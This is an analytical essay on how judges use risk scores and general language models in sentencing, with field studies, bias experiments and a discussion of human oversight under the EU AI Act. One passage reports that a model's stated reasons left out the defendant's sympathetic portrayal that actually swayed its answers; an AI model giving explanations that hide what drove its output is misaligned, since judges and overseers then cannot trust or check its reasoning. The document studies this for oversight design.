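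Virginia used a different score for people convicted of rape or sexual assault. A high score raised the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%, while a low score left the range unchanged. Defendants just above a cut-off received sentences 34% longer than those just below, so judges responded to the higher range. Yet sentences for the group as a whole became shorter after the reform.

Stevenson and Doleac consider the possible explanation that low scores protected judges from political criticism for leniency. Several judges told them that a judge suffers more for releasing somebody who reoffends than for imprisoning somebody who would not have. A low score could serve as a second opinion, so that the judge bears less of the blame. This is only a hypothesis, but it shows how spreading responsibility could make a judge more lenient as well as more severe.

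These results also reflect the choices of prosecutors and defence lawyers, who could see the score while negotiating guilty pleas. Most convictions for felonies, the more serious crimes, came from such pleas, so a tool may shape a sentence before the judge has read the file.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a later study of Virginia, led by Yi-Jen "Ian" Ho, which covered more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. A recommendation for an alternative punishment made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Their jail terms were also nearly a month shorter on average. Because these figures concern only people whom the tool recommended for leniency, they are compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall change if people with higher scores received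 more custody.

Ho also found that about 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with 25.71% when the judge chose incarceration instead. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. That inference seems too strong, because the judge might have imprisoned people who showed warning signs that the score did not include. Such people would have reoffended more often whatever the judge did. Stevenson and Doleac used the cut-offs to compare similar people and found that incarceration reduced reoffending over the seven years after sentencing, no doubt partly because people in prison have fewer opportunities to commit crimes.

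Ho reports that judges treated Black and White defendants about equally based on their risk scores alone. But when the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, judges disproportionately refused it to Black defendants. Black offenders were 6% less likely to get probation than similar White offenders, and their jail terms were a month longer on average. The recommendations did help reduce the gap between men's sentences and women's, which have long been more lenient.

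Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities across the state, although their estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. Disparities did grow in the courts where judges responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges also sentenced them more harshly than White defendants with the same score.

Both studies are consistent with selective adherence, in which a judge accepts a low score for one defendant but doubts a low score for another. Sentencing records cannot prove this because they do not show what the judges believed or everything they knew about the defendants. Still, the pattern suggests that treating overrides as proof of healthy oversight is risky. Ho recommends that judges pause and reconsider when they reject the tool's advice, which might catch some biased overrides. But if judges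 had to pause only when they disagreed, agreeing would become easier than disagreeing.

### What a modest average can hide

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They say the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance, and cite the declining use of the tools in Virginia as a reason to worry less about automation bias.

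Laboratory studies support the first conclusion. In one experiment in the review, participants who saw algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. In another, advice made participants' predictions more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's, so participants must have rejected good advice fairly often. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies of courts and similar settings found that risk tools were associated with lower incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and lower reoffending (odds ratio 0.85), where 1 would mean no difference. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the meta-analysis describes the evidence as weak.

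An average effect close to zero does not necessarily mean that judges ignore a tool. They may be following it toward harsher decisions in some cases and more lenient ones in others. Suppose a tool suggests an extra year for 50 robbers and a year less for 50 others, and the judges adopt every suggestion. The average sentence stays the same, although the tool has changed all 100 sentences. To a lesser degree, changes also offset each other in Virginia, where the incarceration rate did not change, and in Wisconsin, where the use of cash bail remained steady.

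Averaging the weight of advice avoids that problem, because the formula measures movement towards the suggestion, whether up or down. But the average can still combine neglect of good advice with over-reliance on bad advice. Suppose a tool makes a material error in ten of 100 sentences, and judges adopt its suggestion in ten cases and ignore it in the other 90. The average weight is 0.1, which looks like cautious independence. But the judges could have adopted all ten wrong suggestions and ignored all 90 sound ones, perhaps because they were tired and looked for help with unusual cases.

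To identify over-reliance, a researcher has to know which advice was wrong and whether the judge had enough information to recognise the error. None of the field studies in Kentucky, Wisconsin, Utah or Virginia classified individual recommendations this way. Doing so would be difficult for a risk score, because a 35% chance of reoffending is compatible with either outcome. The studies are evidence that judges do not generally follow risk tools blindly, but they do not show how often judges follow a tool when it is wrong.

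Judges also differ in how well they override algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges seemed to make good use of facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The underperforming judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. An average over all 62 judges would describe neither group well, and a court could not tell from its overall override rate alone which kind of judge it employed.

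Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature systematically for their review, and the studies they found cover a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States. Their conclusion that effects have been modest is reasonable for those tools, but it gives European courts little reason to expect the same of a different tool in a system where judges have different careers, workloads and duties to give reasons.

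### From risk scores to written advice

The review excludes tools that retrieve legal information or generate documents, so its conclusions do not apply to AI that summarises a file or drafts the reasons for a sentence. There are several reasons to expect judges to respond differently to such tools.

A judge given a risk score still has to decide what it implies for the sentence, but a draft judgment already includes that decision. Disagreeing with a draft also takes more work, because the judge has to rewrite it, while a score can be ignored. A score adds a document to the file without saving the judge much effort, which may be one reason Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old habits. A drafting tool that saves an hour per judgment gives judges a reason to keep using it, and to read its output less closely when they are busy.

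Written advice can also affect which facts the judge considers. When judges in Wisconsin saw the PSA, they still had the police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer, so they had independent grounds to disagree with it. A judge who learns about the robbery mainly from an AI-generated summary lacks those grounds unless somebody else supplies the missing facts. Errors of omission therefore matter far more for summaries than for scores, and the field studies did not measure them. A proposed number of months in the text may also act as an anchor, and the reasons given for it may make it more persuasive than a number rolled on dice.

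Judges might, however, spot a misquoted statute more readily than a badly calibrated score, particularly if they will have to defend the judgment on appeal. They are trained to criticise legal texts and often work with drafts by clerks, but few of them can assess a statistical formula. Their legal skill probably helps most with errors that are visible on the page. It helps less when a fluent draft omits the repayment to the victim, because a judge cannot learn of the repayment from the draft alone.

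The influence of an AI-generated summary is harder to measure than that of a risk score. A researcher can hide a risk score until the judge has read the file and written down a provisional sentence. If the judge reads a summary instead of the file, the provisional sentence already reflects the tool's selection of facts. The weight of advice could then be 0 because the judge did not move after seeing the suggested sentence, even though the summary had determined where the judge started.

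## What changes when the tool is a general language model

A general model can summarise the case file, suggest a sentence and supply reasons for it in a single reply. In a survey of 112 American federal judges, more than 60% had used a popular AI tool at least once in their judicial work (reported in Minnesota Lawyer, 2026). The evidence on risk scores is only a rough guide to what will happen with general models, because they produce answers differently and make different mistakes.

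### From a case file to a suggested sentence

Suppose the judge in the street robbery case uploads the file and asks for an appropriate sentence with reasons. The software first converts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so somebody may have to shorten a long file. Anything left out cannot affect the answer.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to decide an appeal. The trial judgments averaged about 229,000 tokens, but the model's limit was 128,000, so they first had it summarise the trial judgment and the precedent. They acknowledged that this could remove details critical to the legal analysis. Many newer models accept much longer texts.

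The software then adds the judge's question and any standing instructions from the provider or the court. The judge may never see those instructions. Given all this text, the model uses patterns it learned in training to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

The length of the sentence emerges in the same way as every other word. After "a sentence of", the model might give "four" a probability of 60% and "five" a probability of 40%. A setting called temperature (T) determines how strongly the software favours the likelier token. If each candidate i has a score zᵢ, then:

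probability of i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(zⱼ ÷ T) over all candidates j

If the split is 60 to 40 at a temperature of 1, it becomes about 69 to 31 at 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, the software always picks "four". At a temperature of 1, two judges who submit the same file could receive suggestions that differ by a year, and neither would know how likely the other answer had been.

Many newer models first generate intermediate reasoning, often hidden from the user, which helps them break down complex problems. The order of the visible reply can also matter, because if it begins with "five years", the model generates the reasons that follow as a continuation of text that already contains that figure.

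### Why its reliability is hard to establish

A risk score uses the same list of facts for everyone. A general model uses whatever text someone uploads, so it can take account of remorse or restitution if the file mentions them, whereas a risk instrument may have no field for either. But two robbers with identical records may receive different suggestions because one had a lawyer who wrote a fuller plea.

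Researchers can check a risk score against whether the person later reoffended, but no later event shows whether five years was the right sentence. A court can still count some errors, such as wrong statutory ranges, but the count applies only to the model, instructions and type of case tested. A provider therefore cannot use a model's general test results as an error rate for sentencing robbers in one country.

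A general language model can give different answers to the same question. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) summarises a study in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three models from 2024 which party should win a series of hypothetical legal disputes. Some models gave unstable answers to as many as half of the questions, even at a temperature of 0. Other research it summarises found that slight changes in wording often led to markedly different answers to legal questions.

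The order of the evidence matters too. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested this with six simplified Polish criminal cases and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025 version). Each model rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 in 720 trials. The evidence in each case stayed the same, but the incriminating part came last in some trials and the exonerating part in others. In about half the trials, the model also had to give a preliminary rating after the first part. The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier experiment on Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople.

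| Average final guilt rating | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, with a preliminary rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, with a preliminary rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, with a preliminary rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

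GPT-5.2 was less sensitive to order than either GPT-4o or the human participants, but its answer still changed when the same evidence was reordered. Instructing the models to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify the rating helped little. With GPT-4o, only the instruction to reason carefully reliably reduced the effect of order, by 0.32 points, and no instruction removed it.

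The ratings concerned guilt, so they do not show how many months a reordered file would add to a sentence. But given these results, a court should not ask for a preliminary view halfway through the file without first testing the effect of doing so. This is not an argument against the judge's provisional sentence, which comes after the judge has considered all the evidence.

A false statement in the file could also mislead a model that has access to the correct information. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examined AI systems that evaluate other work, not AI used in courts, and found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change the verdict even when the system could inspect the underlying evidence. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports on a study that found AI "judges" can be "very persuadable". In a sentencing file,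 a police summary might state that the robber never repaid the victim, while a record of the bank transfer appears 200 pages later.

The tool may change while the court is using it. When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment in *Judge AI* with other models, the results varied by model and by temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4.1, released in 2025, tended to decide against the precedent it was given, but at 1.0 it tended to follow it. The decisions of Llama 4 Scout, also from 2025, depended on how sympathetic the defendant seemed, but those of Gemini 3 Pro, from later that year, did not. A supplier that replaces one model with another may therefore change which facts affect the suggested sentence without changing the screen the judge sees.

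Updates also make it harder to investigate past errors. The Dutch inspectorate could use simulations to estimate the effect of OxRec's defects because the tool was a fixed formula. A court that discovers a fault in a general model may be unable to reproduce the old answers if the supplier has withdrawn the version that produced them.

### Do models sentence like judges?

Two studies from the University of Haifa compare the sentences that language models and judges give offenders. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), 123 retired judges and models from three families (GPT, Gemini and Claude) sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Some prompts contained only the task, some added examples, and some told the model to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. All the models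 also deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did.

The second study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), is a pilot that used real cases. The models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts', were similarly severe, and were consistent across repeated runs and across models. Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph (2024) posted the pilot's data file, *AI and Human Judges DATA 171024.csv*, in October 2024, so the models are at least two years old.

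These results make it hard to dismiss general models as arbitrary. If the sentence for the same robbery depends heavily on which judge hears the case, a model that makes stable suggestions could reveal the disparity and help reduce it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges even though cases were assigned at random.

However, the first Haifa study goes further. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, it treats the judges' average as a conservative benchmark. It argues that a model that beats the judges on this benchmark is closer to any plausible correct sentence, but that does not follow if the judges share a bias.

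Suppose the correct sentence for a robbery is 48 months. Half of the judges impose 48 months and the other half 72, so the average is 60 and every judge deviates from it by 12 months. A model that always suggests 68 months deviates by only 8, so it beats every judge on the benchmark, which measures closeness to the average. But its sentence is 20 months too long, because its own deviation of 8 months adds to the judges' average error of 12. A model that always suggested 52 months would get the same benchmark score, even though its sentence would be only 4 months too long.

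A judge and a language model could realistically share the same bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list controlled experiments in which judges or jurors showed gender bias, bias against people from other groups, and hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable once it is known. A model trained on judges' decisions could reproduce such a bias very consistently.

The design also favoured the models because everyone sentenced the same written cases. The judges had little chance to use information the text left out, such as how the defendant answered questions in court, which is one of the main reasons to let a judge depart from a tool's output. Fictional cases therefore mostly measure the inconsistency that human judgement adds and capture little of its benefit.

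*Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* compared how human experts and language models rated invented offender profiles under an established framework for assessing the risk of violence. The models agreed with one another more than the experts did, but they consistently gave higher risk ratings and often recommended more intensive management. The models' greater agreement does not show that they were more accurate, because the offenders were invented and there are no reoffending outcomes to check the ratings against.

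*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on cases based on Chinese judgments and found far less favourable results. The models' sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average, and the average percentage error was 219%. A sentence that is too short cannot be off by more than 100%, so many of the models' sentences must have been far too long. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not use step-by-step reasoning, so current models may well do better. But the contrast with the Haifa pilot shows that a good result in one legal system, with one set of models and prompts, does not guarantee a good result elsewhere.

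### Bias that comes with accuracy

Hu and colleagues mainly studied fairness. They produced 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese judgments by changing one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They excluded certain crimes for which a detail might be legally relevant, such as bribery, where the defendant's occupation might matter. Because they compared different versions of the same case, differences in the seriousness of the crimes could not explain the results.

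Changing such a detail altered the models' output in more than 15% of cases on average, even at a temperature of 0. Of the 15 models tested at that setting, 14 showed more significant biases than chance could plausibly explain. When the defendant's sex affected the sentence, the models were generally more lenient towards women, as earlier research had found human decision-makers to be. They also tended to be harsher towards people with a rural household registration, a known pattern in Chinese courts.

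Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones tended to be more biased, which suggests that a model can get better at predicting sentences partly by learning the courts' prejudices. This also makes closeness to judges' sentences weaker evidence of a model's quality. Newer models were not significantly less biased than older ones, although the test does not cover models released since.

In a smaller test, *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) looked for two biases in five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking). The first bias is a tendency to consider people more moral because somebody has harmed them. Each model rated a student's character in two stories that were identical except that in one, a classmate broke her iPad. The models rated her 0.5 to 1.9 points higher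 on a nine-point scale when she was the victim, compared with 0.5 points higher for people in an earlier study.

The second bias concerns prestige. When the defendant in an embezzlement case was a doctor instead of a receptionist, DeepSeek V3.1 increased the sentence by about a year. ChatGPT 5 Instant increased it by about two months, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced it by about three months. The human benchmark was an increase of eight months. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answer. An expert witness's university affected the models much less than it had affected people.

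Liu averaged only ten valid runs for each prompt, and the human figures come from separate studies, so small differences mean little. The variation between runs is more worrying. In a discrimination case against a company, Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. A judge who asks only once sees one of these figures and cannot tell how much another run might differ.

The models were therefore less biased than people in some respects and more biased in others. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reported similarly mixed results from an experiment on mock jurors in sexual assault cases. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, were more consistent than human jurors and less likely to convict, but showed the same psychological biases. A court cannot assume that a model will offset its judges' biases, because the model may have the same ones.

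### Following rules and weighing circumstances

General models have done very well in tests that have a legally correct answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal was by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. The original researchers had varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic, though sympathy had no bearing on the legal question. GPT-4o decided the appeal 100 times, 25 for each combination.

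Precedent influenced GPT-4o but sympathy for the defendant did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. When precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but only about 40% of the judges did. Law students in the same experiment behaved more like the model. Posner and Saran see this as a reason for doubt, since few people would say that students make better judges than professionals.

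*Silicon Formalism* tested an ordinary dispute about which American state's law should govern a car accident. GPT-5, from 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result in every case. The 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time, which is little better than chance because there were only two options. Given these results, it is no longer plausible that judges will generally catch a leading model's legal mistakes simply by knowing the law better.

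The facts that make a defendant sympathetic can be legally relevant at sentencing. In the war crimes experiment, the sympathetic defendant expressed deep regret and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. That did not affect whether he was guilty, but a German court deciding his sentence would have to weigh his conduct after the crime. Posner and Saran also explicitly told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account. Its answers often mentioned his later efforts but treated them as irrelevant to the outcome.

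GPT-4o may have been right to do so, because the appeal concerned guilt. The experiment therefore does not establish whether models neglect mitigation or handle it well. A perfect score on a question with a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can judge how much a robber's restitution should reduce a sentence.

### Reasons that do not explain the answer

A general model can justify its suggestion in the language of a judgment. In another version of the war crimes experiment, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to evaluate the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge. Whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically now made a significant difference, but the portrayal never appeared in the model's stated reasons, so someone who read only those reasons would have concluded that it played no part.

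The same was true of the human judges, who were influenced by sympathy but did not mention it in their explanations. Written reasons are an imperfect record of how anyone decides. But judges who write their own reasons at least have to work out whether they can defend the sentence, and they remain responsible for the answer. If a model writes the reasons, the judge still has to work out whether the sentence can be defended.

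Convincing reasons are evidence that a sentence is right only if they are harder to write for a wrong one. A busy judge often does find this harder, because trying to justify six years may reveal that the facts support only four. A capable model can probably write a fluent defence of either sentence. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to follow different legal philosophies, it upheld the conviction each time. Legal realists are supposed to consider more than formal rules, but GPT-4o in that role gave policy reasons for the same result.

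Free-form explanations can make oversight worse. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) cites several experiments in which they made people rely more on incorrect recommendations. It also cites evidence that explanations help more when they point people to material they can use to check the answer. For example, if a tool states that "the defendant showed little remorse", a link to the probation officer's interview lets the judge check the claim rather than simply accept it.

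### When errors become rare

The best-known failure of language models in law is inventing cases. Posner and Saran cite a 2024 study in which models did this or made similar errors in 58% to 88% of legal queries, but they found no sign of it in GPT-5. Courts benefit from this progress, though it removes some of the errors that are easiest to catch. Anyone can look up a cited case and find that it does not exist, but nothing in a model's output shows that it left out a mitigating fact.

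Rarer errors also give judges less reason to check. The number that reach a judgment depends on both the model and the judge:

uncaught errors = errors in the drafts × (1 − share that the judge catches)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 drafts contain a material error and judges catch 60% of them, leaving eight uncaught. With a better model, only ten drafts contain an error, but the judges have come to trust the model and catch just 10%, leaving nine. Because a better model can still lead to slightly worse judgments, a court needs to know both how often the model makes material errors and how often judges catch them.

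A sufficiently good model would avoid this problem. If it made one error in 1,000 drafts, at most one could reach a judgment, even if nobody checked the drafts. This is a serious argument for relying on such a model for tasks where a court can define and count errors, such as calculating a statutory range. The argument is much weaker for choosing between four and five years, because there is no agreed answer to measure errors against. The judge's review would also become a formality, so the judge would be accountable for a sentence without deciding it.

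### Experiments with lawyers and judges

The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* notes that many studies of judicial AI test whether the model is accurate. Oversight also depends on what people do with the model's answers, and there is less evidence about that.

The largest experiment, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, a custom assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, with training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT with only a general course on technology and law, and the third took the general course without JudgeGPT. A district with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases per year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of the judges' writing rose slightly, according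 to an AI-based assessment that experts had validated.

The specific training quadrupled use of the assistant compared with the general course. It also shifted use towards improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. This is encouraging evidence that training affects how judges use a general model. However, the experiment measured productivity and quality, not how often judges accepted wrong suggestions. The appeal rate is a poor measure of over-reliance, because nobody may appeal if a draft omits the robber's restitution and the defence lawyer also overlooks it.

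Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted the creditor a default judgment. A creditor can win this way if the defendant does not respond, but the court must first check that the claim meets certain requirements. In 4% of the cases, defects should have prevented the judgment, and in another 10%, inconsistencies should have reduced the amount. Court lawyers had about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

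The researchers then built an assistant from language models that assesses each requirement and links its recommendation to quotations or tables in the file. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The assistant helped most when students had to search many documents, reducing errors by up to 62%.

These results are the best evidence against a purely pessimistic view of general models. Unaided reviewers also miss facts, especially in long files, and a model that finds the right page can improve their review. The citations probably matter. In an earlier experiment with 206 law students, cited in the same paper, highlighting relevant passages in legal complaints reduced the time students needed by 30% without a measured loss of quality, whereas AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

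The task in the debt study still differs considerably from sentencing. Its requirements had answers that trained reviewers could largely agree on, such as whether a sworn declaration was present. The students also had more time than court staff. That makes the measured benefit conservative, as the study says, but it may also have given the students more opportunity to catch the assistant's mistakes than busy court staff would have.

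No published experiment seems to have tested how often sentencing judges accept a general model's wrong suggestion when the case file contains enough information to reject it. The available evidence comes from models sentencing alone, judges using AI for other work, and law students reviewing civil claims. The tests of legal judgement that identify the model version don't cover any model released in 2026. The newest model they cover is GPT-5.2, which was a year old by December 2026.

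### Using a model to find omissions

The debt study suggests a more limited use in sentencing, in which the model checks the judge's draft for omitted facts and cites the pages of the file where they appear. In the robbery case, the model might flag a bank record on page 640 that shows a payment to the victim. The judge can check the record in a minute and then decide how much it matters. A false alarm takes little time to dismiss, whereas a wrong suggestion of five years may influence the judge without anyone noticing.

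Judge Xavier Rodriguez of the federal court in western Texas already works in a similar order in areas of law he knows well. According to Minnesota Lawyer, he does his own preparation, sometimes uses AI to draft the ruling after he has decided, and describes the tool as "an extra set of eyes". Deciding first reduces the risk that the model will determine the outcome, although the draft could still include grounds he had not considered when he decided.

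A list of omissions can also create false confidence. If the model lists three missing facts, the judge may add those and stop looking for a fourth. An empty list is even more tempting to rely on, because it looks like confirmation that the draft is complete. The judge can rely on an empty list only to the extent that the court knows how often the model overlooks facts in the file.

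## Choosing who does the overseeing

Article 26 of the AI Act requires the court to assign oversight to competent people but does not specify who. The court could choose the judge who passes the sentence, a second judge or trained clerk, a standing body that oversees the tool across all cases, or a combination. A judge who works through one file at a time cannot find out how often the tool omits facts.

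| Who oversees | What they see | What they can change | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing judge alone | The defendant, the hearing and one output at a time | The sentence in this case | Checking time in every case | Fatigue or misplaced trust lets an error through |
| Second judge or trained clerk | The file and the draft, but usually not the hearing | The draft, before the judge passes sentence | A second reading | Each reader relies on the other |
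| Standing body | Outputs and sentences across many judges | The tool, its settings and its permitted uses | Permanent staff and access to data | It acts too late for the present defendant, or puts pressure on judges |
| Combination | Both the single case and the pattern, if the parts share information | The sentence and the tool | All of the above, though each part can do less | A fault falls between the parts |

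### Using a tool and overseeing it

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate two roles that people often conflate under the phrase "human in the loop". In the first, the process cannot produce a decision without the person. In the second, the process would finish without the person, but the person can stop or change it. A judge has the first role for the sentence, which does not exist until the judge passes it. For the tool's draft, the judge has only the second role, since the software generates the draft whether or not anybody examines it.

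Baum and Laux think that human oversight, as the law understands it, belongs to the corrective role and requires the person to be prepared and able to intervene. A court therefore cannot prove that it has organised oversight by pointing out that a judge passes every sentence. They treat giving one person both roles as a design problem. In the robbery case, the judge needs to finish a judgment but must also look for reasons to distrust the draft that would help finish it.

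### A judge with a full list

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer has the power to make a relevant difference, knows enough about the situation, has self-control, and has intentions that fit the role.

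A judge who has to pass 12 sentences in a six-hour day has half an hour for each case, including the hearing. Reading one 300-page file at a page a minute would take five hours.

The judge comes closest to meeting the condition of power. She can reject the draft and impose four years instead of five. Sterz and colleagues distinguish options that are merely unattractive from "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference. Rejecting the draft is a real option, even if rewriting the reasons makes her late for the next case. But her power is limited to the case before her, and she cannot restore an earlier version of the tool or stop her colleagues from relying on it. A button for reporting faults to the court is a pseudo-option if nobody reads the reports.

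A bigger problem is that the judge knows sentencing law but probably doesn't know how often the tool's summaries omit mitigating facts or which documents the clerk uploaded. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) covers the interpretation of a system's output but doesn't mention its input. The judge could try to make up for this by checking everything, but MediaLaws' *The Efficiency Paradox of Judicial AI* argues that verifying every fact, reference and step of reasoning in a complex case may take longer than drafting the judgment by hand. If so, the tool can save a court an hour on such a judgment only if the judge skips some of the checks. The article also warns that judges and clerks who routinely delegate drafting may lose the skills they need to spot errors.

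Self-control, in this framework, means being able to choose any available course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A conscientious judge may intend to check the eleventh draft of the day and still fail to notice that a fact is missing. Good character helps prevent such lapses, but giving judges fewer cases a day would probably help more.

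An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risks while giving due weight to other interests. A conflict of roles can interfere with these intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a recruiter who must both invite only the best candidates and prevent unfairness, but can correct unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable. A judge whose court assesses her by the number of cases she completes has a similar conflict. Holding her to account may make her pay closer attention, but if she has to file a report after each override, she may let a doubtful output stand. An overseer's intentions can also be bad, as when a judge practises selective adherence out of prejudice. She may have all the power, knowledge and self-control she needs, and use them to make the sentence less fair. The AI Act offers little help with these problems because it regulates conduct rather than motives.

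Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible, though they caution against reading this as a legal definition. On their account, a judge who could not realistically have known that a summary omitted the repayment to the victim is not morally responsible for missing it, though she remains legally answerable for the sentence. This complicates the argument that a human must decide so that someone is accountable. If a court overloads its judges, each judgment still carries a judge's name, but that judge may not deserve the blame for its errors.

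The framework is more useful for finding weaknesses in an oversight arrangement than for certifying that the arrangement is good enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague because different uses of AI need different degrees of oversight, and they do not try to specify how much a given use needs.

### Adding a second reader

A second judge or a trained clerk can work from the original file without having seen the tool's suggestion. The gain depends on whether the two readers miss different things. If they catch shares a and b of the material errors, and do so independently of each other, then:

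share caught by at least one = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Two readers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if they miss errors independently, but only 60% if the second notices only what the first has noticed. If each reads less carefully because the other is there, and catches only 35%, together they would catch about 58%, slightly less than one careful reader alone. The court can reduce this danger by giving the readers different tasks, such as having the clerk compare the summary with the file while the judge examines the reasoning.

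A clerk may hesitate to correct a judge, so the court has to make clear that raising doubts is part of the clerk's job. A second judge has more standing, but national law determines whether a judge from outside the court hearing the case may take part in its deliberations. It is simpler to let the second reader flag a missing fact and let the sentencing judge decide how much weight to give it.

At 20 minutes a case, a second reading would take 400 hours a year in a court that passes 1,200 sentences annually. The court could limit it to prison terms above a certain length, or to long files, where more can be left out of a summary. Sterz and colleagues say such preselection can help an overseer, but the judge alone must then catch any errors in the cases not selected.

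### Two arguments for going beyond the judge

Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop*, examines what happens if courts make the judges who use AI tools responsible for overseeing them under the AI Act. These judges would review each output and decide whether to override it, disregard it or defer to it. After assessing the judges' responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases, she finds the task "too big" for them alone. She proposes keeping judges involved in a different way, which she argues would meet the Act's requirements and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

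Each of the four attributes can help or hinder in a sentencing court. A judge's responsibility to decide the case before her gives her a reason to check the draft carefully, but not to investigate the tool's performance in other cases. Her legal skill is more useful for checking a draft than for checking a risk formula. She may want both to do justice and to get through her list of cases. Her biases may determine which suggestions she doubts.

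AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, which describes a doctoral project on the subject, warns that judges may use their discretion over a tool differently. Some defendants would then receive more individual attention than others, and any gain in consistency from the tool would disappear. It adds that courts can hardly experiment freely to find the right division of labour when people's liberty is at stake.

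A paper from Tilburg University, *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), examines whether judges have the capacities that the AI Act envisages for overseers. It argues that responsibility should not rest solely with judges, because they may lack full control over the systems. It proposes dedicated oversight bodies that combine human design and human review. Such a body would presumably help decide how a sentencing tool works and whether its results are acceptable.

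The two proposals agree that reviewing outputs one by one is not enough, but they emphasize different remedies. Giving judges the power to suspend the tool and change its settings would address their lack of control, but not the limited time, conflicting motives and bias that matter on Banks's account. The Tilburg paper identifies the need for an institution able to change the tool itself, which better training for judges cannot supply. The ideas seem compatible, since a dedicated body can include judges. Banks's analysis supports giving them a substantial role there, but it also gives reason to doubt that they will oversee well merely because they are judges.

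### What a standing body can do

According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), New York's courts created an advisory committee on AI in April 2024, made up of judges, court administrators, practising lawyers and academics. Its interim policy covers every judge and court employee and makes AI training mandatory. A separate technology division controls which tools they may use. The committee advises that judges may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and should independently validate the output.

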